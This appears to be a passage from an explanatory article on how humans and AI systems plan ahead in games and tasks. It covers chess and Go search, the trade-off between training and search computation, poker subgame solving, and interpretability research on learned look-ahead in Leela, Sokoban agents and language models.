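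Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their planning depth increased by about a quarter of a step per session, or one step in all. A step is one piece placed by either player, and depth is the number of steps in the line of play that the fitted program rated best for both sides. The players' ratings rose by 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. The players also got faster, so the added depth didn't come from taking longer. A thousand people who played on a phone app showed the same increase in depth over their first hundred games.

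The evidence that search depth increases with practice is stronger than the evidence for any particular depth. The program matched people best when it looked four to six steps ahead, which is more than they reported doing. It often kept searching after its choice was settled, and a version that stopped earlier gave lower depths, though they still increased with practice. Searching deeper also didn't always improve play. In another experiment, raising the time limit from five to twenty seconds a move lengthened the estimated search by about half a step but left playing strength unchanged. The fitted program suggests that people with more time also overlooked more, which cancelled out the benefit.

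This result refines de Groot's finding more than it contradicts it. The most experienced players in the laboratory had played about a hundred games, whereas de Groot's experts were among the best players in Amsterdam. A beginner who considers only the next move can improve a lot by also considering the opponent's reply. Two strong chess players may both look far enough ahead for most positions, in which case the stronger one wins by choosing better lines to examine.

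Recognition may even explain why depth increases. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave players of their game a memory test like de Groot's, and the better players more accurately reconstructed the patterns that the program uses to score positions. The researchers suggest that players who take in these patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

### One option at a time

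A fire commander has no list of legal moves, as a chess player does, and may have less than a minute to decide. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1986 study by Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco of how the commanders of firefighting companies make decisions. The commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to save time by comparing just two.

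Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises the type of situation from years of earlier fires, and a plausible course of action comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out and gives the order if it seems to work. If there is a problem, the commander adjusts the plan, and turns to another option only if no easy change will fix it. For example, a commander might think of sending a crew up the main stairs, imagine the fire cutting off their way back, and decide to use a ladder at a rear window.

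The commander's imagined run-through is a look-ahead search along a single line. De Groot saw chess players return to the same move several times and follow it further each time. He called this progressive deepening, and Kahneman and Klein use the term for the commander's run-through. Researchers have since found recognition-primed decisions among military commanders, system designers and managers of offshore oil installations.

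Much of this research relies on interviews about past incidents, and people often can't explain accurately why they made a decision. Researchers also tend to identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, because firefighting has no performance rating like chess's Elo. The studies therefore show how respected commanders decide, but not that a commander who compared three options would have done worse, except where the delay alone would have done harm.

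### When trained recognition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had reason to doubt stories about expert intuition. As a young man in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained confident in them. He and Klein spent several years trying to understand why Klein's commanders were different.

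They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have practiced in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. The outcome of each decision can still be uncertain. Poker meets the first condition because good bets pay off over many hands, even though any single bet may lose.

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs, several of which were missing from the medical literature. The infections produced signs that nurses could learn, and the nurses soon found out whether they had been right.

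Practice with misleading feedback can be worse than no practice. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and his predictions came true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients.

Where cues are weak, simple formulas do at least as well as people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think the rules do better mainly because they use weak evidence consistently, whereas a person may judge the same case differently on different days.

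The need for feedback also limits how far ahead an expert's intuition can reach. A psychotherapist can often see within minutes whether a remark has upset a patient, but may never find out how that patient is doing ten years later. The therapist can therefore be skilled at judging immediate reactions and have no skill at predicting long-term outcomes, while feeling equally sure of both. Kahneman and Klein's extreme case is long-range political forecasting, which they think is impossible.

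Experts in both chess and firefighting recognize a few promising options and check them with a short search. The check depends on the same experience that suggested the options, so it may not help in a truly new situation, such as a fire in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. Similarly, KataGo's search failed against the cyclic attack because it relied on the network's mistaken estimates. Kahneman and Klein describe a partial remedy used by some physicians, who notice when a case fits no familiar category and switch to a slow, deliberate search for the diagnosis.

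## How much does computing during play add to preparation?

A programmer can test how much search adds to a game program by turning it off, leaving the trained network unchanged, and playing that version against the full program. Psychologists can't switch off a grandmaster's ability to calculate, so they have to estimate its contribution from blitz games and memory tests.

### How a network guides a tree search

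AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, combines a neural network with a search. A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so there are nearly a trillion possible sequences of just five moves. AlphaGo Zero uses its network to choose the tiny fraction of sequences it examines.

The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, which is a policy in the terms used here. The other is a value, an estimate of the chance of winning from that position. Before each move, the program repeats four steps many times:

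1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree it has built so far until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates who is winning there and which moves look promising. Older programs finished the game with random moves to get an estimate.
4. Backup: the program carries the estimate back along the path and updates the average result of every move that led there.

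When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

The search's skill comes mostly from the selection step, in which the program picks the move with the highest score, Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant.

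Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 tries. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 12 tries and an average result of 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 4/13, or about 0.68. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 3 tries and an average result of 0.48, so it scores 0.48 + 0.3 × 4/4, or 0.78. The program tries B next because it has hardly explored that move, even though B's results have been slightly worse. Each further try of B shrinks its bonus, so the search returns to A if B's results stay worse.

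During training, AlphaGo Zero also used search to play against itself, and the training procedure then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next searches stronger. DeepMind (2017) reported that the program, which started from random play, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. Because of this training, the network already contains the results of millions of earlier searches, and turning off search during play removes only the computation for the current position.

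### The same programs with and without search

AlphaGo Zero is about 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than with its network alone, according to *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019). By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 100,000 games against the full program. That estimate is rough because the ratings are so far apart, but the gap is clearly very large.

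Even a small amount of search helps. Wang and colleagues rate KataGo's network without search at about 2,738 on a list of professional players, the level of a weak professional. Eight passes through the search tree per move add roughly 325 points, and 512 passes add 1,762, bringing the program to about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. Between 8 and 512 passes, each doubling of the search adds around 240 points on average. These estimates come from games between versions of KataGo, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform against an opponent that targets its weaknesses, as the cyclic attack does.

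The type of search seems to matter less than whether the program searches at all. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) compared several search methods in the board game Hex, each with 800 tries per move. One method adjusted the policy during play instead of building a tree, and tree search was only about 20 Elo points stronger on average. Every method clearly beat the network without search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. The programs included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles as AlphaZero.

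| Elo rating in the tournament | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network picks the move | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value network rates the position after each legal move | 1992 | 2418 |
| Tree search with 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 |

With full search, Leela rates 566 points higher than its policy network alone, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.96 per game against it. Ruoss and colleagues class the middle row as play without search, but the program there looks one move ahead, like the greedy agent described earlier. That one-move lookahead accounts for 126 of the 566 points.

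Better preparation produced a gain of similar size. Leela's policy network is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's and comes within 180 points of AlphaZero with search. It is also much faster, choosing a move in about 4 milliseconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with 293 milliseconds for AlphaZero's search.

The gain from search is much smaller in chess than in Go, but the two figures aren't a fair comparison of the games. The programs did different amounts of search, and strong chess programs often draw, which keeps their ratings closer together.

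### Grandmaster-level chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues also wanted to know how well a network could play if trained specifically to play without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, work that would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

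They then trained networks to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. The largest, with 270 million parameters, rates each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

In blitz games against humans on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. When it played mainly against other programs, or bots, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap:

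- Humans tend to resign lost positions, but bots play on. The network is bad at finishing games because several moves may all have a predicted winning chance near 100%. It can switch between different ways of winning without completing any of them, and each extra move is another chance to blunder.
- Humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the site in effect has two separate groups of players. A rating of 2300 in one group needn't mean the same strength as 2300 in the other.
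- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that a single blunder explained most of its losses to bots.

Nobody has measured how much each reason contributes to the gap, but the separate groups of players probably account for a good part of it. Stockfish, with the settings used to produce the training data, was rated 2713 against bots. If the two groups' ratings were on the same scale, the network's 2895 would make it stronger than Stockfish, which it was imperfectly imitating. Against bots, the network is rated 414 points below Stockfish, which is more believable and gives the network an expected score of about 0.08 per game against Stockfish.

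The 2895 rating also depended on a little search by a separate engine, Stockfish. When the network gave its top five moves a winning chance above 99%, the researchers checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed it, played Stockfish's choice among those moves. This helped the network finish games it was already winning, but it doesn't explain how the network reached winning positions against strong humans.

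### Why memorisation cannot explain it

Chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before, so a network trained on 530 million positions could not play whole games just by recalling Stockfish's answers. In a fresh sample of Lichess games, only 14.7% of the positions had appeared in the training data, and most of those came from the first few moves.

The puzzle results are stronger evidence. Ruoss and colleagues tested the network on 10,000 chess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct. The network solved 95.4% of them, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. It was also far too small to store the answers. The training data took up 1.2 terabytes, while the network's 270 million parameters, at four bytes each, take up about one gigabyte.

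The network must therefore have learned something that carries over to new positions, but only up to a point. A smaller network from the same study was rated 2054 against bots in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960. Ratings in the two forms may not be strictly comparable, but the 515-point drop suggests that much of the network's skill depended on the kinds of position that arise from the usual start.

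Later networks play better with less computation. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network called Chessformer on 500 million games that an earlier program played against itself using search. They changed how the network represents relations between squares, making it easier, for example, to connect a bishop with distant squares on its diagonals. With 243 million parameters, Chessformer reached a rating of 2347 when it chose a move directly and 2385 when it evaluated the position after each legal move, compared with 2299 for the 270-million-parameter network on the same scale. The direct version used about a thirtieth of that network's computation.

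This is still far below Leela's 2858 with search, although the two ratings come from different sets of games. In some positions, though, a trained network evaluates more accurately than a very large search. Leela once defended a lost position against Stockfish by building a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the game as an easy win for itself, and its evaluation stayed high for more than 100 moves. Chessformer, without search, gave a draw a 76% chance and rated the only move that held the position far above the alternatives. The network had learned to recognize fortresses, while Stockfish's search couldn't look far enough ahead to find that its advantage wouldn't lead to a win.

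### An exchange rate in Hex

If training and search can both make a program stronger, a designer has to decide how much computation to give each. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, where two players place tokens to connect their own two sides of a diamond-shaped board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and then varied the amount of search used with them during play.

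On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play. This trade-off held until the search covered only a single position.

Suppose a program has to examine 450 positions before each move to reach a certain strength. After ten times as much training, a network of the same size would need to examine about 30, and after a hundred times as much, only 2. In general, multiplying training by T divides the computation needed during play by about T^1.18. The largest search Jones tried examined 512 positions, so roughly 200 times as much training would replace it entirely.

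Whether more training or more search during play takes less total computing time depends on how much the program will play. Suppose a program trains for one hour and takes 1.5 seconds per move, and training for ten hours instead would cut this to 0.1 seconds. The additional nine hours (32,400 seconds) would save 1.4 seconds per move, so the longer training would take less time overall after about 23,000 moves. It therefore makes sense to train more for millions of games and search more for a single important one.

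Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than training, so the near-equal exchange between the two surprised him. He explains that a search can do so much with so little computation because it only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's moves in every position it might meet. Similarly, a driver who finds a bridge closed needs only one new route, not a route for every combination of closures.

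Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. Perhaps more computation just gives a program more strategies to choose from, though Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

The exchange rate between training and search may not apply to larger games. On a 9×9 Hex board, training can reach perfect play in just under three hours on one graphics card, after which search can't improve play. Adding one row and one column multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. If this trend continued, a 13×13 board would take about 300 days on the same card. In Go or chess, no realistic amount of training removes every mistake, so search can still correct some of them.

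### Recomputing a poker hand

Poker programs need a different kind of search because a player doesn't know the exact position of the game. Heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁴ in the solved limit version.

To prepare for a game of that size, programmers build a smaller version that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. They solve it and use the result as an approximate strategy for the real game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) calls this strategy a blueprint. Subgame solving improves on the blueprint during play by recomputing the strategy for the rest of the current hand in finer detail.

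In chess, a program can search using only the current position. The same approach can fail in poker, as Brown and Sandholm show with a simple game. Somebody tosses a coin, and only the first player sees the result. That player can sell the coin, which on average earns 50 cents if it landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. Otherwise, the second player guesses how it landed, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong.

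The second player should guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time, so that the first player has no reason to prefer selling or letting them guess. Under either option, the first player earns an average of 50 cents if the coin lands heads and loses an average of 50 cents if it lands tails.

If the selling prices are swapped, so that tails earns 50 cents and heads costs 50, the second player should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the rules and payoffs for guessing are the same. The best guess depends on what the first player could have earned by selling, a part of the game they never reached. Likewise, the best response to a large bet in poker depends partly on how else the opponent could have played the same cards.

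Additional computation during play can make a strategy much worse. A simple way to recompute a strategy during a poker hand is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, and to estimate their cards from that assumption. This often works, but it fails badly if the opponent knows about the assumption. In one of Brown and Sandholm's tests, the blueprint lost 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the best possible counter-strategy, and recomputing in this way raised the loss to 397 thousandths.

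Safer methods add an imaginary choice at the start of the recomputed part. With any given hand, the opponent may play on or accept the amount they could have won against the blueprint. They would play on with any hand that could win more against the new strategy, so the program is led to defend against those hands. In their strictest form, these methods guarantee that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm's versions that use estimates of what the opponent could win have a weaker guarantee but usually perform better.

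Recomputing also helps when the opponent makes a bet the blueprint doesn't cover. If the blueprint covered bets of 100 and 200 chips and the opponent bet 150, older programs treated the bet as either 100 or 200. An opponent could choose bets for which this gave a poor response. Nested subgame solving instead computes a new response to the actual bet. The program uses the result as its blueprint for the rest of the hand and repeats the calculation if the opponent makes another such bet.

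Brown and Sandholm tested the value of computing during play in a reduced poker game. They gave one player a bet size that was missing from the other's blueprint, the strategy computed before play. When the second player rounded the bet to a size in its blueprint, the best possible counterstrategy won 1.465 big blinds per hand. When the second player used Brown and Sandholm's best version of nested solving, which computes a response to the actual bet during play, the best possible counterstrategy won 0.119 big blinds per hand.

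### Claudico, Libratus and Pluribus

Claudico, an earlier poker program from Brown and Sandholm's university, Carnegie Mellon, took most of its moves from a prepared strategy and recomputed only in the final betting round. In 2015 it played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost 732,713 chips, or about 0.092 big blinds per hand. The loss was not quite statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

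In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's new program, Libratus, played four top specialists for 20 days. It won 17,640 big blinds over 120,000 hands, or 0.147 big blinds per hand, and the win was statistically significant at the 99.98% level. The professionals had a good reason to play well, since they shared a $200,000 prize according to their results.

Libratus played the first two of the four betting rounds by looking up its moves in the blueprint. It started nested subgame solving in the third round and then recomputed after every bet by its opponent. Starting earlier would have meant solving a much larger part of the game.

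The change from a loss to a win doesn't measure the value of search alone. Libratus also had a better blueprint. Brown reports in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* that computing it took 3 million processor-core hours and cost about $100,000. Libratus also kept preparing between sessions of the match by computing additional responses to bet sizes the professionals had used. The two programs didn't face exactly the same players, either.

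A later program, Pluribus, needed much less computation. Its training cost less than $150, and it ran on 28 processor cores, compared with 1,200 for Libratus. In June 2019 it played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em over 12 days, against five human professionals at a time. It won, and the result was statistically significant at above the 95% level after the researchers used statistical methods to reduce the effect of luck.

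Pluribus needed so little partly because its search could stop before the end of the hand. Stopping early is difficult when players have hidden information, as Brown shows with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against that strategy, the opponent's best replies to rock, paper and scissors all have an average value of zero.

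If a search stops after the first player's choice and uses those values, every choice looks equally good, but the values are correct only as long as the first player sticks to the original strategy. The search might instead return a strategy that plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. An opponent who knew this would always play paper. The first player would then lose 1 point 80% of the time, with rock, and win 2 points 10% of the time, with scissors, for an average loss of 0.6 points.

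Pluribus avoids this by giving the opponents several ways to continue from the point where the search stops. A strategy that relies too heavily on one action then does badly against at least one of them. In a six-player game, unlike a two-player one, an equilibrium strategy isn't guaranteed to avoid losing, but the method worked well in practice.

### Twenty seconds and a factor of 100,000

Noam Brown, by then at OpenAI, said at the TED AI conference in October 2024 that letting a poker program compute for 20 seconds had improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. He cited this poker result while introducing OpenAI's o1 language model, which reasons at length before answering.

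The claim is probably based on experiments like those in Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper. In these programs, the "model" is the blueprint, and its size is largely the number of buckets, or groups of similar hands, that the programmers use. The table shows how much the best possible counter-strategy wins, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so lower numbers are better. Flop hold'em and turn hold'em are versions of no-limit hold'em shortened to end after three and four shared cards, respectively.

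| Game | Buckets | Blueprint alone | With subgame solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In turn hold'em, giving the blueprint a hundred times as many buckets only halved the loss, from 684.6 to 345.5. Subgame solving reduced it to 113.3 with the original 200 buckets. If each further hundredfold increase in buckets cut the loss by the same proportion, matching that result without subgame solving would take about 180,000 times as many buckets as the original, which is close to Brown's figure.

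Most of that factor is extrapolation, because the largest blueprint tested was only 100 times the size of the smallest. The factor would also mean 36 million buckets for about 55 million distinct situations, so the program would hardly be grouping hands at all. Estimating the rate from only the 2,000- and 20,000-bucket results gives a factor above 500,000, which would require more buckets than there are situations.

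The results for flop hold'em need no extrapolation, and the factor is far smaller. In the small version, a blueprint with 200 buckets and subgame solving did about as well as one with 30,000 buckets and no subgame solving, so search helped slightly less than a 150-fold increase in buckets. This factor is close to the 200-fold increase in training that would replace Jones's largest search in Hex, although buckets and training computation are different measures of preparation.

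## Do systems that never search learn to look ahead internally?

A chess network that chooses its move in a single pass may still work out later moves during that pass. If Ruoss and colleagues' network reached its grandmaster-level rating this way, its success shows that a system can plan without a search program, but not that it can play well without planning.

### How researchers look for a future move

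A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer passes a large set of numbers, called activations, to the next, until the last layer produces the output. To find out whether a network looks ahead, researchers examine these activations for information about future moves.

One way to test for look-ahead is to train a probe, a small separate program, to predict something such as the move after next from the network's activations. A probe sometimes succeeds by computing the answer itself, so researchers also train one on a network with random parameters and compare the results.

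A successful probe still doesn't prove that the network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a language model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future numbers, but counting in twos takes no planning. A probe can also detect information that the network contains but never uses.

Researchers therefore also intervene on the network's activations. In activation patching, they run the network on a chess position and on a slightly altered version of it, then copy a few activations from the second run into the first. If the network's preference for the right move drops sharply, the replaced activations held information the network was using. In steering, researchers add a chosen set of numbers to the activations to push the output in a particular direction.

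### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network with the search turned off. The network is similar in design to Ruoss and colleagues' network and at least as strong. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which gave the researchers an idea of where to look for evidence of look-ahead.

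In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. The researchers guessed that the network would store information about that move on h4, where the rook lands.

They tested the guess on thousands of puzzles. On average, patching the third move's destination square in one of the later layers was equivalent to lowering the right first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching whichever of the 61 squares not directly involved had the most influence in each puzzle was equivalent to a drop from 50% to only about 37%.

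The network also has a component that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network that control how information passes between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. Their probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

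The 92% applies only to a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move. They removed the ones that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also removed the ones Leela got wrong, since there was no reason to expect the right continuation inside the network. That left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game, where many positions are quiet. The selection also favoured sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent didn't reply on the square of the first move.

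Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the seventh being the player's own fourth. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some groups and almost none in others. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves, and its accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on a random network. Leela therefore seems to look at most seven moves ahead, and only in favourable puzzles.

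Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play. To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz picked 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves about equal probability. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, as one would expect if it were comparing the two. Because Cruz chose only puzzles where the two moves were about equally probable, the result doesn't show that the network compares lines routinely.

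### Correct moves that the network overrides

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, since revised) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the same network often computes the right move but plays another. They switched off the later layers' contributions to see which move the network would have chosen at each stage. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle or late layer, but another move then overtook it.

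They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" with Jenner and colleagues' filters, except that they kept puzzles where an intermediate layer had the solution and the final output was wrong. The same filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles. They also required the network to find all of the player's later moves once it was shown the positions in which they arise. This makes it likely that the network can follow the winning line, but excludes many puzzles where look-ahead fails, so the collection can't show what share of Leela's mistakes come from overriding a correct solution.

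Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Sacrifices occurred in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. In 97.0% of them, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

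Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these puzzles. They tested this by steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved.

The 71.7% may overstate how often steering recovered a solution the network had already computed. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had got right before. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive could help even where it hadn't computed the answer. Steering in random directions helped much less, which still suggests that safe play is a large part of the problem.

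Search can correct these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The network would have learned the correct moves in training if such positions had come up often enough.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

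*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game through trial and reward. "Model-free" means that its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for trying out moves. Unlike Leela's policy network, the agent has a memory that lasts from one step to the next and is updated three times before each action.

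The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the probes' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

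Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans by steering its activations along the directions their probes had learned. They built levels with a short and a long route, and steered the agent towards the long one. When they did this in its last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% under random steering. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 4.1%. Each test used 200 levels, but these were rotated and reflected versions of only 25 designs.

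The agent also benefits from extra time. The researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which allowed 15 more updates of its memory. The plan they decoded then predicted the agent's later actions more accurately, and the agent solved more levels. During training, this benefit appeared at about the same time as the decodable plans. The benefit is difficult to explain with a fixed set of reflexes, because the board doesn't change while the agent waits.

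In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network of this kind. Some of its activations store the direction in which a box will leave each square. The connections between them encode how each push changes the box's position, which lets the network extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. So training produced part of a model of the game, even though the designers hadn't supplied one.

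The study by Bush and colleagues is the clearest case of learned planning in a system without a search program. But the puzzles were small, with fixed rules and full information, and they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a less specialised environment.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, chose possible rhymes for the second line of a couplet before it started writing that line. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it could have started the line without choosing a rhyme and looked for one at the end. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and its limits.

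Anthropic's researchers gave a language model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found activations for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed those activations, the line ended in "habit", and its earlier words changed too, so that hunger was "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The change in the earlier words is the most important evidence because it suggests that the model was writing towards the rhyme. But the researchers relied on a small number of examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect.

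Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared average activations at the end of lines with different rhymes, and used the difference to steer the models from one rhyme to another. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original would have. To check whether the second line led up to its rhyme, they removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even small ones.

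That conclusion depends on how much advance work counts as planning. In most of the models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, which the next line must rhyme with. Changing the activations there may be like changing the word itself, which the model can attend to again at any later point. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models.

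Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar divide among Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt whose first line had a different ending. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the couplets took the new rhyme. In every other model, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect was close to zero. Those models had the information at the line break but relied on the earlier rhyme word. The 63% is a rough estimate, since it comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

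### Does planning grow with scale?

Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead to it. They looked for this in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

In the simplest task, each model completes the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. Suppressing the largest model's activations for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models responded to these changes in the same way, so they seem to have a weaker version of the mechanism.

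The results for couplets were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it usually wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, it retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme often changed the last word and also changed some earlier words, but those earlier words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The researchers found signs of planning over short phrases, such as a representation of "night" before the model wrote "in the night".

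These results are compatible with those of Maar and colleagues, who tested only whether a line's wording fits its rhyme better than expected by chance. It can fit slightly better even if the model wrote most of the line without planning a rhyme. Size evidently helps but isn't sufficient, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model shows. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct earlier words even when the model would have chosen badly. Reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes, may encourage it more.

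### How many steps fit into one pass

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured the depth of internal planning with a puzzle that has no obvious shortcut. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model is given all the connections and the end of one path, and must name the first point after the center on that path without writing anything else, so it has to trace the whole path internally. With five paths, a random guess is right a fifth of the time.

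| Model | How it learned the task | Longest paths with better results than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Further training on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

These are the most generous figures, because "better than guessing" is a low standard. They are also limits on what the models discovered when trained on paths of only one length and rewarded only for the final answer. Models trained on five-step paths could handle up to eight steps when tested, though models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps learned nothing useful. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones. When models could write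 out their reasoning, they solved 20-step puzzles after very little training.

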